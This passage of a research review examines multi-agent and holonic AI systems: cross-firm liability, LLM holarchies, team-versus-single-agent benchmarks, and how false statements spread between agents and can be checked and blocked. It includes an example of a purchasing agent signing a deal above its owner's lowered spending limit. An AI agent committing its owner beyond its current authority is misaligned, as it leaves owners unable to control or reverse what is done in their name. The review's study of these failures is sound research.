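| Open environment | A haulier's agent finds an unknown broker online | Nobody | Limit what its agents can commit to, refuse to deal, or go to law |

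Simulations and some real incidents support this analysis of what could go wrong, but it doesn't include estimates of how often each failure happens. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents into larger systems, and many of the agents that negotiated with other firms were still negotiating with a person.

The first difficulty is finding out what happened. If a container goes missing between a shipping line's agent and a haulier's, each firm has only its own records. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities and a common log that nobody can alter without being detected, with each firm signing the entries for its own agents. A signature shows that the firm vouches for the entry, but it may still be false.

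Another risk is that an agent may commit its owner to something the owner no longer wants. In one of their examples, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, notices partway through the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it signs a deal above the new limit. If both agents belonged to the same company, a manager could cancel the order. Between companies, the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's disputes procedure. Asking the owner to confirm before signing would have prevented the mistake, and a cooling-off period would have made it reversible. Both slow deals down, so a firm might reserve them for large ones. Neither helps with confidential data, because the sender can't take back what the other firm has read.

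Holons complicate liability in a way the framework doesn't discuss. An outsider deals with the head, which may have made promises on behalf of members from several firms. If a member fails to deliver, the outsider needs to know whether to claim against that member's owner or the head's. If the holon existed only for that job, as TeleTruck's vehicles did, it may have dissolved before anyone notices the damage. Before their agents join, the firms would have to agree on who pays and who keeps the records.

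## Do these designs work for teams of language-model agents?

When a factory furnace bids for a job, it sends the order holon a finishing time, a number with a precisely defined meaning. Agents built on large language models mostly send each other ordinary prose. The software that runs the team copies one agent's message into the next agent's prompt, and nothing in the format shows whether the sender checked a statement or guessed it.

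Language models sometimes write fluent statements that are false or unsupported, called hallucinations. A simple format check would reject a finishing time of 45:80, but it would accept "the customer moved its data to a new server in March" whether or not that was true. Messages also omit information, because an agent has to compress everything it has read into a few paragraphs. Groups of these agents can agree on a shared word without a leader, but to do useful work they also need to be right.

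### A holarchy of language models

Ashfaq and colleagues propose a holarchy in which every holon has its own language model. Each holon has three layers:

- **Reasoning.** The language model interprets requests and draws up plans.
- **Communication.** This layer turns the plans into commands through the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for controlling robots. It also exchanges data with other holons.
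- **Capabilities.** These are the things the holon can do, such as drive or fly.

They also borrow specialised roles from factory control. Supervisor holons coordinate whole systems, planner holons turn broad goals into tasks, task holons carry out those tasks and adjust them along the way, and resource holons represent machines and people.

In one example, a passenger wants to cross a city. The passenger's holon sends the request, in everyday language, to a supervisor at the top of the system. That supervisor contacts two other supervisors, each responsible for one constituent system, and the three agree on a plan to drive, fly and then drive again. The first drive has a sub-plan, with steps as small as driving 50 metres along a street. In principle, this lets the car change its route without anyone replanning the flight.

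In an earlier version, all the holons shared one central language module, which Ashfaq and colleagues dropped because it worked against the holons' autonomy. But every request still enters through the top supervisor, and the design has no fallback if that supervisor fails or misinterprets a request. A request may also pass through several models before it reaches the car. If five models in a row each interpret it correctly 98% of the time, all five interpret it correctly only about 90% of the time.

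Ashfaq and colleagues call the framework conceptual and have not tested it. They suggest simulations to measure how the system handles more vehicles, unexpected events and idle time, how fast it responds and how satisfied its users are. None of these directly measures how often one holon passes a false statement to another, which is probably the main new risk of putting a language model in every holon.

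### One agent against a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent.** The agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator gives out subtasks and checks the results over several rounds.
- **Decentralised.** Every agent exchanges messages with every other, and they debate until they agree.
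- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send some messages directly to each other.

The study covers 260 combinations of task, model and team. It uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every form had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, so each member of a team could do less reasoning than an agent working alone. The table shows how three of the forms changed the success rate relative to a single agent.

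| Task | One agent's success rate | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

On a sixth set of tasks, done on the command line, independent agents gained 2% and centralised teams lost 19%. The software and command-line results each come from only 20 tasks, so small differences there mean little.

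Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations. Crafting in Minecraft suits a team less well because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralised team gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although any agent could have seen both. It used its budget on messages.

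Across all the results, the average success rate was 46.6% for one agent, 46.3% for centralised teams, 47.7% for decentralised teams and 45.2% for hybrids. The choice of task therefore mattered far more than whether a coordinated team had a centre. Independent agents succeeded only 37.0% of the time, though a simple vote might have helped them. A single agent also took far fewer turns, about 7 on average, compared with 28 for a centralised team and 44 for a hybrid.

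Kim and colleagues suggest that a team stops helping once a single agent working alone succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This fits the results for financial analysis, software and Minecraft, but not for the office tasks, where debate helped even though a single agent succeeded 63% of the time. The threshold comes from dividing one regression coefficient by another. The first is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the second is no longer significant when the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. The idea is plausible because a good agent leaves less for a team to improve, but 45% is a rough guide at best.

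The orchestrator doesn't necessarily need the best model. In web research, centralised teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than those with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, for all three companies' models. This may help in choosing the head of a holon. However, in a further test of 13 mixed teams, the centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

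### What the 17.2 means

In the study, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and an orchestrator holds this to 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of the teams' failure rates to a single agent's, because a single agent already fails on 53% of the tasks.

Kim and colleagues define two measures with similar names. The task-level ratio is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. They report a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, but the ratio calculated from the average success rates is 1.18 for independent agents and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other teams. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which use the text agents produce as they work to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause.

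Independent agents never read each other's messages, so the factor of 17.2 is not evidence that errors spread between them. The factor also had no significant effect on success by itself once the regression included the other coordination measures.

The breakdown by type of error is more informative:

| Type of error | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12–19% | 17% | 9% | 12% |
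| Accumulated calculation errors | 21–24% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
| Forgetting earlier information | 16–25% | 24% | 8% | 11% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | None | None | 2% | 3% |

Having an orchestrator or peers check agents' work appears to reduce the mistakes agents make alone, but introduces a few that only teams can make. In hybrid teams, misunderstandings rose to 12%, and calculation errors were more common than for a single agent. Kim and colleagues blame the complexity of the hybrid's rules. Holonic designs may have the same problem, because they also tend to combine direction from above with negotiation between neighbours.

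### Between a centre and equals

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs that fall between the two extremes, using the same five agents, all running on Qwen3-Next-80B. In the centralised version, a controller plans the work, picks agents and reviews their results. In the decentralised version, whichever agent has the task decides whether to do it, split it or pass it on.

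At each extreme, one of these versions does the whole task. In the 13 settings in between, a coordinator splits the task, sends each piece to either version at random, and combines the answers. These settings differ in the size of the pieces and in the share that goes to the decentralised version. The table shows accuracy at the two extremes and at two settings with small pieces. In one of these, almost all the pieces go to the centralised version, and in the other, they all go to the decentralised version.

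| Test | Whole task, centralised | Split, centralised | Split, decentralised | Whole task, decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 22% | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 62% | 60% | 58% | 48% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 66% | 82% | 86% | 84% |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 56% | 63% | 70% | 55% |
| SMFR (further reasoning problems) | 24% | 41% | 34% | 4% |

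Peng and colleagues report that an intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of six cases. The sixth case repeats MMLU-Pro with agents that had practised on similar questions. They don't conclude that mixing the two versions causes the gain, and the table supports their caution. Splitting the task raised the centralised version's accuracy by as much as 53 percentage points. Once the coordinator split the task, moving all the pieces from one version to the other changed accuracy by at most 13 points, and not always in the same direction.

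So in every intermediate setting, a central coordinator did the step that seems to have mattered most. The very low score for puzzles in the first column probably reflects a weakness of that controller more than of central control. The "five of six" is also partly luck, because the best of 13 noisy averages has a good chance of beating two others, and Peng and colleagues ran each setting only two or three times.

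On every test, the variance in accuracy from run to run was 1.1 to 4 times as high with larger pieces as with small ones. A designer who needs predictable results may prefer small pieces even where larger ones score slightly better on average.

### What each level loses

A head that summarises its members' reports has to leave something out. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates how much, using a model in which N findings enter at the bottom of a tree and pass through k levels of summarising. The number that reach the top is

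Y = C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ)

Here C is the chance that an agent carries forward a finding when it has no others to deal with, and μ is the chance that an agent correctly understands its instructions from the level above. The exponent δ measures how quickly findings get lost as an agent takes in more of them. Based on records of agents at work, C = 0.571, μ = 0.939 and δ = 0.34.

Dividing the work among levels of agents doesn't reduce the loss from crowding. If each agent handles b findings, crowding multiplies the number that survive by b^−δ at each of the k levels. Since b^k = N, the combined factor is N^−δ for any number of levels. Each extra level also causes a separate loss, leaving only 0.571 × 0.939, or about 54%, of the findings that would otherwise arrive.

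The argument for extra levels is that they reduce how much the top agent has to take in. This matters because the top agent keeps its notes for the whole job and can't easily delete anything from them, whereas a subagent's notes disappear when it finishes. The top agent takes in all N findings with one level, but only N^(1/k) summaries with k levels. The table shows the model's results for 100 findings, assuming that 2% of the items any agent takes in are wrong.

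| Levels | Findings that reach the top | Chance that the top agent takes in nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% |

The model scores each design by multiplying the two results, and by that score two levels are best here. The best number of levels grows very slowly, to three for 10,000 findings and five for 100 million. If this is roughly right, a deep holarchy of language-model agents is rarely worthwhile.

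However, this protection depends on the model's optimistic assumption that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If a summary is wrong whenever any of its ten findings is wrong, 18% of the summaries contain an error. The chance that the top agent receives no errors then falls back to 13%, the same as with one level. Real summaries probably fall between these two cases, since a head may notice some errors and pass on others.

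The estimate of C is also pessimistic. It comes from cases where a web search returned one result, and the result counts as lost if the agent didn't mention it in its next turn, even if the agent ignored it because it was useless. He acknowledges this, and also that one value of C may not fit every level, because a subagent's report differs in kind from a search result.

### Why a hub is the worst place for an error

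Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single false statement spreads through a team. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i is relying on the statement in round t. While few agents have adopted it, the model is approximately linear:

s_i(t + 1) ≈ (1 − r) × s_i(t) + β × Σ s_j(t)

The sum covers the agents whose messages i reads. β is the chance that one such message persuades agent i, and r is the chance that an agent drops the statement in a given round. The error grows at first if β × λ is greater than r, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. For a hub with two-way links to n workers, λ is √n.

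Suppose a hub has four workers, β is 0.3 and r is 0.2. If the hub starts with the false statement, then after one round the hub still holds it with probability 0.8 and each worker holds it with probability 0.3, so an average of 2.0 agents hold it. If a worker starts with it, the average is only 1.1, because only the hub reads that worker's messages. As long as the linear model applies, an error that starts at the hub of n workers eventually affects √n times as many agents as one that starts at a worker, or ten times as many when there are 100 workers.

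To test this, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice and counted how many others came to rely on it. They used six common software frameworks, which arrange agents in chains, around hubs or in meshes where everyone can read everything. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. They then compared starting points in two hub-based frameworks:

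| Framework | Spread from the hub | Spread from a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

A hub that rejects a worker's error protects the rest of the team, which fits the lower error rates of Kim and colleagues' centralised teams. But no worker is in the same position to protect the team from the hub's errors.

The growth condition is less useful than the comparison of starting points. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to their data, r was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the statement once they had adopted it. With r that low, almost any team with messages going back and forth meets the condition. In a chain where messages only go forward, λ is zero and the condition predicts no growth, but an error can still pass from agent to agent until they all have it.

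Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. They measure this by counting the contaminated rounds before someone intervenes. The count rose from 1.0 when the intervention came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6. This is expected, because a later intervention leaves more time for contaminated rounds. The increase means there is more to clean up, but it isn't evidence that the clean-up is less likely to succeed.

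The proposed remedy checks the messages between agents without changing the links. A program breaks each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends back any that conflict. In tests with deliberately planted errors, the program kept the error out of the final result in 94% of runs when it fully checked every uncertain claim. When it fully checked only those from hubs and other influential agents, it kept the error out in 93% of runs and used a little over half as much computation per usable result. Asking each agent to review its own message first kept the error out in 32% of runs.

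Detecting errors helped little when the checker couldn't block them. With checking on but blocking off, only 3% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2% with no protection. This suggests that a holarchy should concentrate its checks on the heads and let the checker block messages.

### When later agents correct earlier ones

Errors don't always spread. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers planted no errors in the 500 main runs, so the mistakes were the models' own.

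The three-agent chains improved from 0.42 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 (the evidence supports everything) to 1 (it supports nothing). Of the claims the researchers followed from one agent to the next, 55% were corrected or weakened, 7% got worse, and another 15% disappeared or changed when they shouldn't have. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, so part of the improvement came from saying less.

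The order of the models makes these results hard to interpret. The averages for each model exactly match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA-3-70B may have scored best because it had two drafts to improve on, or because it makes fewer unsupported claims in any position. Running the same chains in a different order would help settle this.

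Jamshidi and colleagues describe the process with a simple equation:

h_next = α × h + m

Here h is an agent's error score, α is the share of it that the next agent inherits, and m is the error that the original request contributes, for example by being ambiguous. If α is below 1, the score settles at m / (1 − α). With α = 0.5 and m = 0.1, it settles at 0.2 however many agents join the chain. Under this formula, each improvement should also be smaller than the last, but the averages imply that the score fell by 0.071 at the second agent and 0.079 at the third. The discrepancy is small, but it adds to the suspicion that the change of model caused part of the improvement.

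A single agent that looked up documents before answering reached 79.8% accuracy, about three points higher than the three-agent chain's final output, but it made more unsupported claims.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Xie and colleagues, because the errors were different. An agent can compare a false statement about photosynthesis with what its model learned in training, but it usually has nothing to compare with a false notice about its own project. Teams are probably much better at correcting the first kind of error, but errors in much of the information that holons exchange, such as bookings, breakdowns and customers' requests, would be of the second kind.

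### How many links?

Agents need links to compare answers, but errors can spread through the same links. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, work out when a network can have enough links for reliable answers while still limiting the spread of errors. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. An agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

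An error starts to multiply when each affected agent goes on to affect more than one other agent on average. Suppose an affected agent exposes each neighbour to the error 0.12 times on average before someone corrects it. If an exposed agent believes the error one time in three, each agent can have up to 24 neighbours without errors multiplying, and 16 to 24 neighbours are enough for reliability. If an exposed agent believes it two times in three, the limit falls to 12 neighbours, which is too few for reliability.

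This assumes each new link adds more communication. If each agent instead has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its neighbours, adding links weakens each link, and the number of links no longer affects whether a new error starts to multiply. The vote also assumes agents make mistakes independently. Copies of the same model often make the same mistakes, so real teams may need more links than the example suggests, or may never reach the target.

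Niu and colleagues then ran a test with six agents based on the model grok-4.3. One agent started with a false answer, and the researchers counted how many of its neighbours adopted it:

| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error | Share of all other agents eventually affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

A third of the neighbours adopted the error in every case, but the test's design almost guaranteed this. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own information and a score of 0.80 for the false report, and two of the six agents had scores below 0.80. The model chose the information with the higher score in all 420 decisions except ties, when it gave no answer. The test confirms that more links expose more agents, but it can't show how readily language-model agents accept each other's reports without such scores.

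### Nested and very large teams

None of these experiments compared a holarchy with a flat team of the same agents. Kim and colleagues tested flat teams and teams with one hub, Xie and colleagues tested chains, hubs and meshes, Jamshidi and colleagues tested chains, and Niu and colleagues tested flat networks. A model by He covers nested teams, but its constants come from agents that weren't nested in this way. The design tested by Peng and colleagues is the closest to a holarchy, because its coordinator sits above a controller that directs its own workers. But the same five agents do all the work, so there are no separate groups with their own heads.

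Xie and colleagues' linear model allows a theoretical comparison. With 100 workers under a single hub, λ is √100, or 10. In a holarchy with ten heads of ten workers each and one agent above the heads, λ is √20, or about 4.5. If agents adopt an error from one message in ten and half of the affected agents drop it each round, the growth factor is 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 with the single hub and 0.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.95 in the holarchy. The same error would spread under the single hub but die out in the holarchy, because no agent there is linked to more than eleven others.

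The advantage depends on agents dropping errors fairly often. Xie and colleagues measured values of r close to zero. At those values, the error would grow in both teams, and the holarchy would only slow its growth. The holarchy would also lose findings at its extra level. A designer would have to weigh the slower growth of errors against the lost findings, and the right balance probably depends on how well the heads check what they pass on.

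There is also little experimental evidence about very large teams. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents and found that gains usually faded before that. They conclude that in teams of more than three or four, each agent has too little room to reason, but this assumes a fixed budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. That budget gives nine agents about 530 tokens each, but would give 10,000 agents, the size of OpenAI's largest reported group, less than half a token each. A company running 10,000 agents must have a far larger budget, so the limit doesn't apply to it. A nine-agent experiment also can't show whether so many agents would work better in nested groups.

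Everyday use offers no evidence on nesting either. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* includes records of 7,244 sessions with the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex. The main agent called on a subagent in only 7.8% of them, usually one at a time, and no subagent called on another. Main agents tended to delegate early and became slightly less likely to delegate as their notes filled up. By He's estimate, a second level gives better value for money only in jobs with more than about 400 findings. The typical session had between 20 and 40, so most of these jobs would not have needed a holarchy.
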